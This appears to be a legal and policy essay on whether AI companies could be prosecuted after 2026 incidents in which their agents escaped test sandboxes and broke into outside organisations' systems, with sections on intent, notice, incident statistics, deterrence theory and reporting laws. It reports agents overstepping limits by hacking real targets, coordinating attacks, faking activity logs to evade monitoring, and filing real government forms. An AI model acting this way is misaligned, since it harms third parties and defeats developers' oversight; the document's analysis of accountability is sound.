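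The break-ins with known dates come in a different order when sorted by when they happened:

| Break-in | When it happened | When the tester found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | late September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
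| UK AI Security Institute, GitHub users | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. This offence fits what the agents did at Hugging Face quite well, and it does not require damage.

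Someone commits another of the Act's offences if he "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that this offence could cover a company that runs a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some link to the outside world.

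The argument seems to leave out the first half of that offence, which is intentional access. Suppose a student deliberately logs in to a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes a server. She is guilty, although she never wanted to crash anything. But if she carelessly leaves a program running, and it enters the hospital's network and crashes the same server, she has not committed this offence, because she never intended to enter the network. Recklessness about damage, however great, can't substitute for that intent. Even a neighbouring offence that requires no mental state about the damage requires intentional access.

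The Justice Department instructs its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's ..." at the time, according to the guidance quoted in Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. OpenAI says nobody there knew that its agents had been inside Hugging Face until about a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI had meant its agents to hack, but only test targets that it was entitled to attack.

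### The Morris worm

Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted to show how poor its security was, and he tried to limit the copying so that nobody would notice. The program spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris argued that the government had to prove he had intended the damage. A federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction, holding that under the Act as it then stood the government only had to prove he had intended the unauthorised access.

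The case does help prosecutors in one way, because it means a company can't defend itself just by saying that its software acted without supervision. Morris was responsible for where his program went, even though he did not choose the individual computers or give it further orders. But he released it to get into computers where he had no account, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay where they were.

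The same difference limits the relevance of a more recent case that Cohen and colleagues cite, a civil suit over a remote software update that damaged a Porsche's systems. The court allowed the claim of intentional access to proceed, but the carmaker had meant to send the update to the car. The closest AI equivalent of the Morris worm would be an agent that a researcher releases online to see how many strangers' computers it can enter, while hoping it does no harm.

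### Whether prosecutors could charge a company

At the Senate hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the Hugging Face incident would make it read like an indictment with a confession in it. He is probably right, but prosecutors can't legally make that replacement, because respondeat superior requires a guilty human. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent may well act intentionally, but that its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

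Ohm's replacement also works less well for Anthropic. If a manager tells an employee that everything he can reach is a simulation, and the employee then breaks into a real company, he may have made an honest mistake. But that mistake would not excuse him for carrying on once he knew the company was real, as Claude did in the four runs against the same company.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act "as the statute exists today". Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, is more open to prosecution. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, he said, the department would have to use its discretion to decide whether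 to make an example of the company.

Discretion only matters if there is a crime to prove, and on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Bailey has the better argument. Zweiback would need a different statute, or evidence that someone knew about a break-in while it was happening. For instance, an engineer might see an agent inside a stranger's network and leave it running to see what it does next. The company would then have an employee who knew the access was unauthorised and chose to continue it. OpenAI's responders were in a somewhat similar position on 27 June, but the network they were looking at was OpenAI's own.

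The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should spend its resources on people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that approach, the FBI would not investigate any of the companies that disclosed break-ins. The approach is narrower than the Act, under which an operator who knowingly sends an agent into someone else's network commits a crime whatever the model's makers intended. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, described a broader approach, saying that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

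### Did only the first company have an excuse?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks these doubts about intent get weaker with every incident. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first organisation could say it did not know its models could act like this, and that now that it has happened several times, another break-in would be at least "knowing".

Kajunju's argument treats two kinds of knowledge as one. A company can know that its models are capable of breaking into strangers' computers without knowing that a particular test will lead to a break-in. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so an engineer who started a single run had good reason to expect nothing unusual. If Anthropic had repeated the whole programme with the same open connection, several more break-ins would have been likely. The argument is therefore strongest against a company that keeps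 testing at that scale without fixing what went wrong. Even then, expecting some break-ins would be very good evidence of recklessness but not quite the same as intending to enter somebody's computer, and the present Act requires intentional access.

Kajunju's concession to the first company looks too generous. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May and had handled two alerts by 5 July. Fortune (2026) reports that, shortly before the July announcement, OpenAI published a separate post about the same internal model escaping its sandboxes in other tests, though without entering another company's systems. OpenAI did not say when those escapes happened. If staff knew of them before 7 July, they would be the most specific notice the company had.

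METR had also given a public warning on 19 May, in a report on the risk of AI agents acting outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary, the report analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour and concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments". All four companies later disclosed break-ins. The warning was too general to show that anyone knew a particular sandbox would fail, but it makes it hard for any of the four to say that nobody had thought of the danger.

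One company's incident can be notice to another if people there hear of it and have reason to think they face the same danger. Companies in this industry hear of each other's incidents quickly, and Anthropic was searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI had described agents getting through an unknown security flaw, while the Anthropic and Meta models went through a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic's post of 30 July was a closer warning for Meta, because it described the same kind of mistake at the same testing company. Meta disclosed its incident only six days later, so its test may well have come before that post.

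An August letter to Meta, which Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester published on her U.S. Senate (2026) website, described such misconfigurations as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". If another Meta model now gets out through a connection that nobody checked, the company can hardly call it unforeseeable.

Break-ins that a company committed earlier but found later do little to support Kajunju's argument. Every company break-in in the table happened before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, but the discoveries made in August and September did not change what anybody had known in June. The Medicare breach came three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and would have been a strong warning, but it doesn't count as notice for July because nobody had noticed it.

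This uncomfortably rewards a company for not checking its records. The law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but it doesn't treat an ordinary failure to check that way.

A company's conduct after it finds a break-in can still be evidence. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and took at least 29 more days to tell the Australians. Three days after identifying the last of the incidents, Anthropic began telling the organisations its models had entered. The comparison is not entirely fair, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and Anthropic about 141,000. In the Bank of New England case, the jury could treat months of delay after the event as evidence of the bank's earlier attitude, and a prosecutor might use OpenAI's delay in the same way.

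Only the UK AI Security Institute's incident, of those in the table, began after 21 July. The institute's agent started contacting strangers four days after OpenAI's announcement, with internet access that the institute had chosen to give it. If a company had done the same, Kajunju's argument would fit that case better than it fits any of the American ones.

### One attack by 700 agents

A prosecutor could count the Hugging Face attack in several ways. About 700 agents took part. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports roughly 17,600 hostile actions and says the agents also got into four accounts on four other online services. In *New York Central*, each rebate was a separate crime although all came from one agreement. If prosecutors could prove intent, they might likewise charge the entry into each victim's systems separately.

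None of those numbers helps much to prove what OpenAI knew. Nobody at the company noticed the attack while it was happening, so the 700th agent gave it no more warning than the first. The useful number is how many times a person learned something alarming and could have acted on it. By that count, OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack: around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July. As far as OpenAI's report shows, staff did not learn from any of them that an outside organisation had been a victim.

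The 700 show that the behaviour wasn't a fluke by one agent. But they aren't 700 separate pieces of evidence, because the agents shared their methods on the message board and, by the afternoon of 11 July, most of those active on it had joined in. This was closer to one collective event than to 700 independent ones. Anthropic similarly treated four runs against the same company as a single incident. Counting each run would have doubled its total from three to six without changing what anyone at Anthropic knew.

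### The executive order and the Hawley–Murphy bill

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security, on 2 June 2026, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. Cohen and colleagues write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That overstates what an executive order can do. It can make these cases a higher priority for the Justice Department, but only Congress can change what access is illegal.

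They advise writing down each decision to reduce safeguards, with the reasons and the names of the people who approved it. A careful record of this kind is a good defence against a charge of recklessness, though prosecutors could use a careless one to identify who knew about the risk.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed changing the Act itself. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. When Hawley announced the bill, he said it would cover reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

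The version 葉 describes is stricter on developers. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and it would make most of the argument about first and later incidents irrelevant, because the first break-in could be a crime as easily as the fourth. Any company that runs hacking tests on its models knows that they can hack, so a trial would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking, but this wording leaves it unclear whose recklessness counts.

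The bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases alongside the federal government. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Like Florida's proposal, the bill could not punish the 2026 intrusions that came before it.

Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help much, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a place but is limited by the need to prove intent, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Slabe's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would also avoid the need to prove intent. Several other Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

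The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called them "morally binding", which suggests nobody can enforce them in court. They might still matter if Congress passes a law that makes liability depend on whether a company had reasonable safeguards, because a prosecutor could ask why the company had not kept the commitments its own chief executive signed.

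### Investigations and suits

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, according to Lowenstein Sandler. By 24 September the FBI had not announced an investigation of any of the companies, though Hawley had opened one in Congress. In early October lawyers were still discussing criminal charges as a hypothetical. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and gave the government another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

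The first suit came from an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September over the Hugging Face incident, under the state's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Around the same time, Anthropic warned that liability for what autonomous AI does is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

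The group wants an injunction that bars OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It isn't asking for money. The injunction would change OpenAI's position if another agent got out, even though it may sound like an order to obey the law. A court can hold a company in contempt for breaking an injunction, and in civil contempt proceedings it generally doesn't have to find that anyone meant to break it.

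## What a second incident proves

Elimu Kajunju's view that only the first AI company could plead ignorance is a claim about knowledge. A second incident can also support the cruder inference that a company is probably careless, whatever its staff knew. That inference is weaker if careful companies often have accidents too.

### One incident, then two

Suppose that careful makers of delivery robots average 0.1 serious incidents a year, careless makers average 1, and one maker in five is careless. These numbers are imaginary. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly *k* incidents in a year:

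P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

Here λ is the average number of incidents a year, e is about 2.718, and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. A careless maker (λ = 1) has about a 37% chance of exactly one incident and an 18% chance of exactly two. For a careful maker (λ = 0.1) the chances are 9% and 0.45%.

A prosecutor wants to know something else, the probability that a maker with a given record is careless. Bayes' rule gives the answer by combining the Poisson figures with the share of makers that were careless to begin with. The easiest way to see how it works is to imagine 10,000 makers, 2,000 of them careless, and count how many of each kind end the year with each record:

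| Incidents in the year | Careful makers | Careless makers | Chance that a maker with this record is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,239 | 736 | 9% |
| 1 | 724 | 736 | 50% |
| 2 | 36 | 368 | 91% |

One incident raises the probability that a maker is careless from 20% to about 50%, and two raise it to about 91%. Each further incident multiplies the odds by ten, because careless makers have incidents ten times as often.

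Even a 91% probability that a maker is careless would be a poor basis for a conviction, because 36 of the 404 makers with two incidents are careful but unlucky. The probability also depends on the share of makers assumed to be careless. If that share is only one in 20, the probability is 18% after one incident and 68% after two. "Careless" here only means having a high accident rate, which falls well short of showing that anyone consciously disregarded a risk.

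### The same two incidents in a bigger fleet

Now suppose every maker runs ten times as many robots. This multiplies each maker's exposure (the amount of use over which incidents are counted) by ten, so careful makers average 1 incident a year and careless makers average 10. Of the 10,000 makers, about 1,472 careful ones and 5 careless ones will have exactly two incidents. The probability that a maker with two incidents is careless is now about 0.3%.

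The two incidents are now strong evidence of care, because a careless maker of that size would have two or fewer in only about one year in 360. With four incidents, the probability of carelessness would still be only 24%, but with five it would rise to 76%. A prosecutor can therefore infer very little from two incidents without knowing how much people used the company's product.

Choosing the right unit of exposure can be difficult. For Waymo's school bus violations, the right unit is the number of stopped buses the cars met. The 100 million miles they had driven are a poor substitute, since hardly any of those miles pass a school bus. Counting agent runs has the same problem, because a run in a hacking test with an open internet connection offers far more opportunity for a break-in than a run that summarises a spreadsheet. The mine-safety criteria count violations per 100 hours of inspection,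 which adjusts for how long inspectors looked but not for how much mining went on.

### Where the formula breaks down

The Poisson formula assumes that incidents are independent, which is often false for copies of one model. Suppose a careful maker releases a bad update once every ten years on average, and each bad update causes ten collisions before anyone can withdraw it. The maker averages one collision a year, and at that rate the Poisson formula puts the chance of exactly ten in a year at about one in ten million. Yet such a year occurs about once a decade. Anyone who trusted the formula would wrongly conclude that the maker had become much more careless. It makes more sense to count the bad update as one failure.

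Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a real case that is hard to count. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. One fault could explain all 20, so they are closer to one or two incidents than to 20 as evidence of how careful Anthropic is. Whether the August applications deserve separate treatment depends mostly on whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed the ones in May.

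A single incident can also be more informative about future danger when many products run the same software, as the Federal Aviation Administration's forecast after the first 737 MAX crash showed.

The formula also works only if the rate stays the same, but companies change their systems between incidents. If the robot's maker replaces every camera after the first broken hip, and a robot then hits someone because its brakes fail, the second collision is weak evidence about whether the maker took the first one seriously. If the second collision happens at sunset, after the maker said it had fixed the cameras, it is worse for the maker than the formula implies, because it casts doubt on how well anyone checked the fix.

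A document can prove more than either collision. Suppose that half of careless makers, but only one careful maker in 100, have a memo showing that a senior manager read a specific warning and did nothing. Finding that memo multiplies the odds of carelessness by 50, while a second incident multiplies them by ten. With one incident and the memo, the probability of carelessness is 98%. The memo also identifies a person and shows what she knew, which a count of incidents can't do.

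METR and Redwood Research did not look for evidence of this kind when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### The economic case for tolerating a few accidents

Economists have an argument for leniency towards a first offence that goes beyond the weakness of the evidence. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, considered offences that people may commit deliberately or by accident, such as leaving income off a tax return. The tax authorities can see the omission but not the reason for it. If they deal with each person only once, they can punish every omission, including honest mistakes, or punish none and encourage cheating. If the same people file returns repeatedly, the authorities can do better by looking at each person's record.

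Let α be the chance that an honest person commits the offence by accident in any one period. After *t* periods, Rubinstein's authorities punish a new offence only if the share of past periods with an offence is greater than

α + √(2*k*α(1 − α) × ln ln *t* ÷ *t*)

where *k* is any fixed number above 1 and ln is the natural logarithm. The part after α is an allowance for bad luck, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. With α at 10% and *k* at 1.1, the threshold is about 23% after 10 periods, 15.5% after 100 and 10.7% after 10,000. The economist Eric Rasmusen explains why in a set of notes on the theorem, Rasmusen (2001): after 1,000 periods, even a rate slightly above α is unlikely to be luck.

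The allowance has to shrink at the right speed. If it stayed at five percentage points, a cheat could deliberately offend in an extra 2% of periods forever and almost never be punished. Without any allowance, the authorities would keep punishing honest people whose records happened to be slightly worse than average. Rubinstein's allowance shrinks slowly enough that an honest person's record exceeds the threshold only a finite number of times. Anyone who keeps cheating, even slightly, eventually exceeds it, so staying honest is the better choice.

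The rule has some appeal for AI because even careful companies will have accidents, and fear of prosecution for each one could keep useful products off the market. But it never punishes a first offence, because a company with a clean record cannot exceed the threshold.

It also rests on strong assumptions. The periods go on forever, each presents the same choices, and both sides care only about their long-run average result. The authorities know α, announce their policy in advance and remember every offence. For an AI model released last month, nobody knows how often a careful developer would have an accident, and the rate may change with the next version.

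Rasmusen also points out that, oddly, people in the model gain as much from an accidental offence as from a deliberate one. That makes sense for unpaid tax, but the robot's maker gains from skipping tests, even when nobody gets hurt, and gains nothing from a collision.

### When the first incident is a catastrophe

Rubinstein's rule is unsuitable for catastrophes because it relies on long-run averages. Even if one incident does as much harm as a million ordinary ones, its harm averaged over an endless series of periods is zero. By this measure, society could let every company cause one catastrophe and be no worse off. Rubinstein did not intend the rule for such cases. He excluded once-and-for-all situations, such as murder, where he wrote that the law has to choose between risking injustice and weakening deterrence.

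The threat of punishment for later incidents also deters only a company that expects to still exist when they happen. Suppose a start-up can save $10 million by skipping safety tests. It knows the first incident will go unpunished and a second will bring a $50 million fine. If it sees only a 10% chance of a second incident while it can still pay, the expected fine is $5 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. A very harmful first incident makes this problem worse, because the civil claims may bankrupt the company before it can have a second.

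*On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives a reason to consider a company's record while still punishing the first offence. In its two-period model, anyone punished in the first period gets a record, which raises any sanction in the second. Suppose the fine is $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for a second, and a company sees a 50% chance of being caught again. The record then adds $1 million to its expected costs, which is half of the $2 million difference between the fines. The first offence therefore effectively costs $2 million, which makes the company less likely to commit it.

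*Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2012) nonetheless explains that economists have struggled to justify heavier penalties for repeat offenders. If the penalty for an act equals the harm it does to society, it should deter the acts that ought to be deterred, whatever the offender's record. This objection is weaker where the law caps fines far below the harm, as it did when PG&E paid about $3.5 million over a fire that killed 85 people. The threat of a larger fine next time can then make up some of the difference. That threat would do little to deter a company that expects to be bankrupt by then, though the company would still pay the fine for its first offence.

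Both arguments are most persuasive for small, frequent harms, such as a self-driving car passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone. Neither is a reason for a prosecutor to excuse a first incident that kills many people.

### Whether anyone would see the pattern

A prosecutor can only act on a pattern that somebody has noticed. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no general US law requires AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. But a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data.

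California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems. The main differences between California, New York and the EU are these:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
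| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident with at least a reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases |

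The Article 73 deadlines come from *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for software developers. New York's wording about belief matters because California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A Californian company that suspects an incident therefore has a reason not to finish investigating it.

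The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that reports should help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns" early. The American laws give outsiders much less chance of spotting a pattern. California publishes only an annual summary, and New York exempts the reports from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's emergency office and attorney general may share reports with other parts of government, but not with other developers whose models could fail in the same way. An incident that one company reports may therefore never put its competitors on notice.

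The state laws would not cover the maker of the delivery robots unless it also trained frontier models. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that this limit leaves out some of the most worrying systems. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads.

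### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that the incident arguably didn't have to be reported under any of the three state laws. New York's law wasn't yet in force, but all three define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three of these require serious harm to have happened already. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control count only if someone dies or gets hurt. Another category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

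The remaining category covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the testing condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking within a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* disagrees, saying the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording favours Arnold and Llerena.

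They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR's investigation later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so this condition now looks easier to meet. The condition about catastrophic risk is still a serious obstacle, because the attack injured nobody and people can reasonably disagree about how much we can infer from it about future disasters.

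A California emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR had not yet published its findings, but the official might well have reached the same conclusion if it had.

OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, but even in the EU it was unclear whether the law required a report, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but courts don't have to follow the guidelines.

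In an earlier episode, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the episode, so an official looking for a pattern in its reports to the AI Office would have missed it.

California is now trying to close the gap, and OpenAI has asked the state to toughen its law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In November 2026 the state government recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing. Lawmakers have drafted bills, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting" (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). But the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would displace the incident-reporting rules of all three states, according to *Congress moves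 at tech pace*, a commentary from July. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the practices that federal agencies published soon afterwards are voluntary.

### The advantage of not looking

A rule that punishes repeated incidents gives companies a reason not to look for them. Suppose two companies each have eight incidents a year, and prosecutors bring charges when they learn of five. One company reads all its logs and finds all eight. The other reads a quarter of its logs and finds about two. If prosecutors learn only about the incidents the companies find, they would charge only the first company.

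Rubinstein suggested a correction for offences that go undetected. If the authorities discover only half of them, they can roughly halve the threshold. But he treated the chance of discovery as fixed, and an AI company can lower that chance by monitoring its systems less.

The 2026 break-ins show how much a company can miss. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only when it searched for them. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had no such incidents, and Meta and Google each later disclosed one.

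Mandatory reporting is a partial answer. If a company has to report every incident it learns of, keeping quiet is itself a violation, and the case against Cruise showed that prosecutors can prove a false report much more easily than recklessness. But a company that never learns of an incident has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that duties that depend on risk assessments have a similar problem, because without minimum standards a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less. California's law has this weakness, because large developers choose which assessments to make and send summaries of them to the state.

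LawAI therefore recommends that California also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A company that reads only a quarter of its logs would then have to justify that choice, even if it had found nothing. LawAI also recommends requiring developers to report near misses and preserve evidence of incidents for five years. These changes would help prosecutors establish what a company knew before anyone was hurt.

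Companies may still fear that an honest report will help to convict them. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends testing safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Too much protection would make a pattern rule useless, since prosecutors could not use the reported incidents to prove the pattern. But if the protection is too weak, the companies that report most candidly would give prosecutors the strongest evidence against them.

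act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the EU rules, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The report would still be good evidence that the company knew about the danger. One compromise would be to spare the company punishment for the incident it reported, but let prosecutors use the report against the company if it did nothing and the same failure happened again.

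## Four ways to write the rule

Protecting a company that reports an incident only makes sense if the incident could otherwise be a crime, and many AI incidents are not crimes under present law. Legislators who want to change that must decide whether one serious harm is enough and what prosecutors have to prove about the company. Existing laws and recent proposals offer four main options. The law could let courts infer the company's state of mind from its systems, require a pattern of incidents unless the danger was obvious, make it a crime to refuse to obey an official order, or make it a crime to fail to prevent a single serious harm.

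An invented case shows how much the choice matters. An AI agent maintains a hospital's computer network. One night, while repairing a fault, it shuts down the whole network for six hours, and a patient dies because his monitor's alarm never reaches the nurses. The agent has never shut down a customer's network before. In testing, it shut down a simulated office network in two of 400 runs, both times because that was the quickest way to clear a fault. The head of product at the agent's maker read about both near misses. She had engineers instruct the agent to ask a human before any shutdown, but she left it able to shut down the whole network. She released it after another 100 runs went well.

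Under current American law, a prosecutor would need to show that she or someone else at the maker committed a crime. She knew about the danger but tried to fix it, so a charge of recklessness could easily fail.

### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

One option is to treat the agent's acts as the maker's own. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that companies answer for employees because they control them and benefit from their work, and that both reasons apply to algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he turned this into a test, under which a company employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. The maker would probably meet the test because it built the agent and sells it. The hospital might also meet it because it gave the agent access to its network, even though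 it knew nothing about the near misses.

Most crimes also require a mental state. Diamantis would infer a company's mental state from patterns of injurious conduct, whether people or algorithms caused the injuries. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* he proposed that juries infer what the company as a whole intended from the circumstances and its other acts, as they do with a human defendant.

His best argument is that the present law rewards automation. He warned on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that if only an employee's misconduct can count as the company's, companies will become immune from most civil and criminal liability as software takes over their work. By 2022 he thought some companies had noticed this and were automating to limit their liability.

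The hospital case involves one death and two tests that hurt nobody, so there is no pattern of injuries. Slabe objects that a pattern may be difficult to prove, and cites METR's account of how complex and expensive such investigations are. Investigators could partly overcome this difficulty by rerunning the agent a thousand times on copies of the hospital's network. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, treat intentionality as a measurable behavioural profile with features such as purpose, foresight and coherence. *Operational Agency* would use an AI system's pursuit of goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of human fault. Tests like these could show whether the shutdown was a fluke without waiting for more patients to die, but not what anyone at the maker knew beforehand.

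The Australian law professor Elise Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience*, relies less on counting incidents. Her model, "systems intentionality", finds a company's intentions in the systems, policies and practices it actually uses, even if these differ from its official policies. In her view, a pattern of incidents is only what outsiders observe and does not by itself show intention or its absence, but it may be a sign that a system is producing the incidents. Prosecutors can also examine the system itself, through staff training, pay incentives, sales scripts and complaints procedures.

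From 2015 to 2019, for example, companies in the Australian financial group AMP used software that automatically charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice. Bant argues that the software was working as designed, although directors of large Australian banks had blamed similar charges on poor systems or administrative errors. AMP knew that customers die and had no working method of stopping the fees when they did. Under Bant's model, a court could find that AMP acted deliberately without identifying an employee who wanted to charge dead customers.

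The High Court of Australia gave this approach some support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. It removed safeguards meant to prevent it from enrolling people who were unsuitable or did not realise they were signing up, and from keeping them enrolled until it could claim their fees. According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, the college claimed about A$54 million for such students.

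The court unanimously ruled against the college. Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, reasoned that a company can know and intend things through its systems, without proof of what any responsible individual was thinking. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, says that two more judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis, which would give it a majority of four. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, is more definite that they supported it.

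Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* predicts that the *Productivity Partners* decision will extend to wrongdoing through AI. That seems plausible where the AI does what the company set it up to do, as AMP's fee software did. But the case was civil and concerned unconscionable conduct. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* explains that the college could be liable without intending the risk to materialise, because its system had created a foreseeable risk that did materialise. Many serious crimes require more than creating a foreseeable risk that materialises.

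Bant's own example suggests that one event will seldom prove intent. If she follows a cake recipe and gets pancakes, the first few attempts look like mistakes. But if she keeps following the same recipe, and especially if she starts selling the pancakes, she means to make them.

The exception is a system that can work only by harming people. National Exchange, an Australian company, sent shareholders in another company unsolicited offers to buy their shares for much less than they were worth. The second page gave a correct range of values, but 257 people accepted anyway. Bant points out that the business could be profitable only by taking advantage of vulnerable people. A court could have seen that from the plan, without counting victims.

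The agent's maker gains nothing when a hospital loses its network, so one shutdown cannot show that the maker wanted it. Recklessness is a more realistic finding. Bant would let a court base it on risks that are obvious from the system itself, or on repeated harm that the company did nothing to correct. The maker gave a hospital an agent that had twice shut down an entire network and could still do so, which looks like an obvious risk. The maker's best defense is the instruction to ask first, and a court would want to know how well the maker had checked that the agent obeyed.

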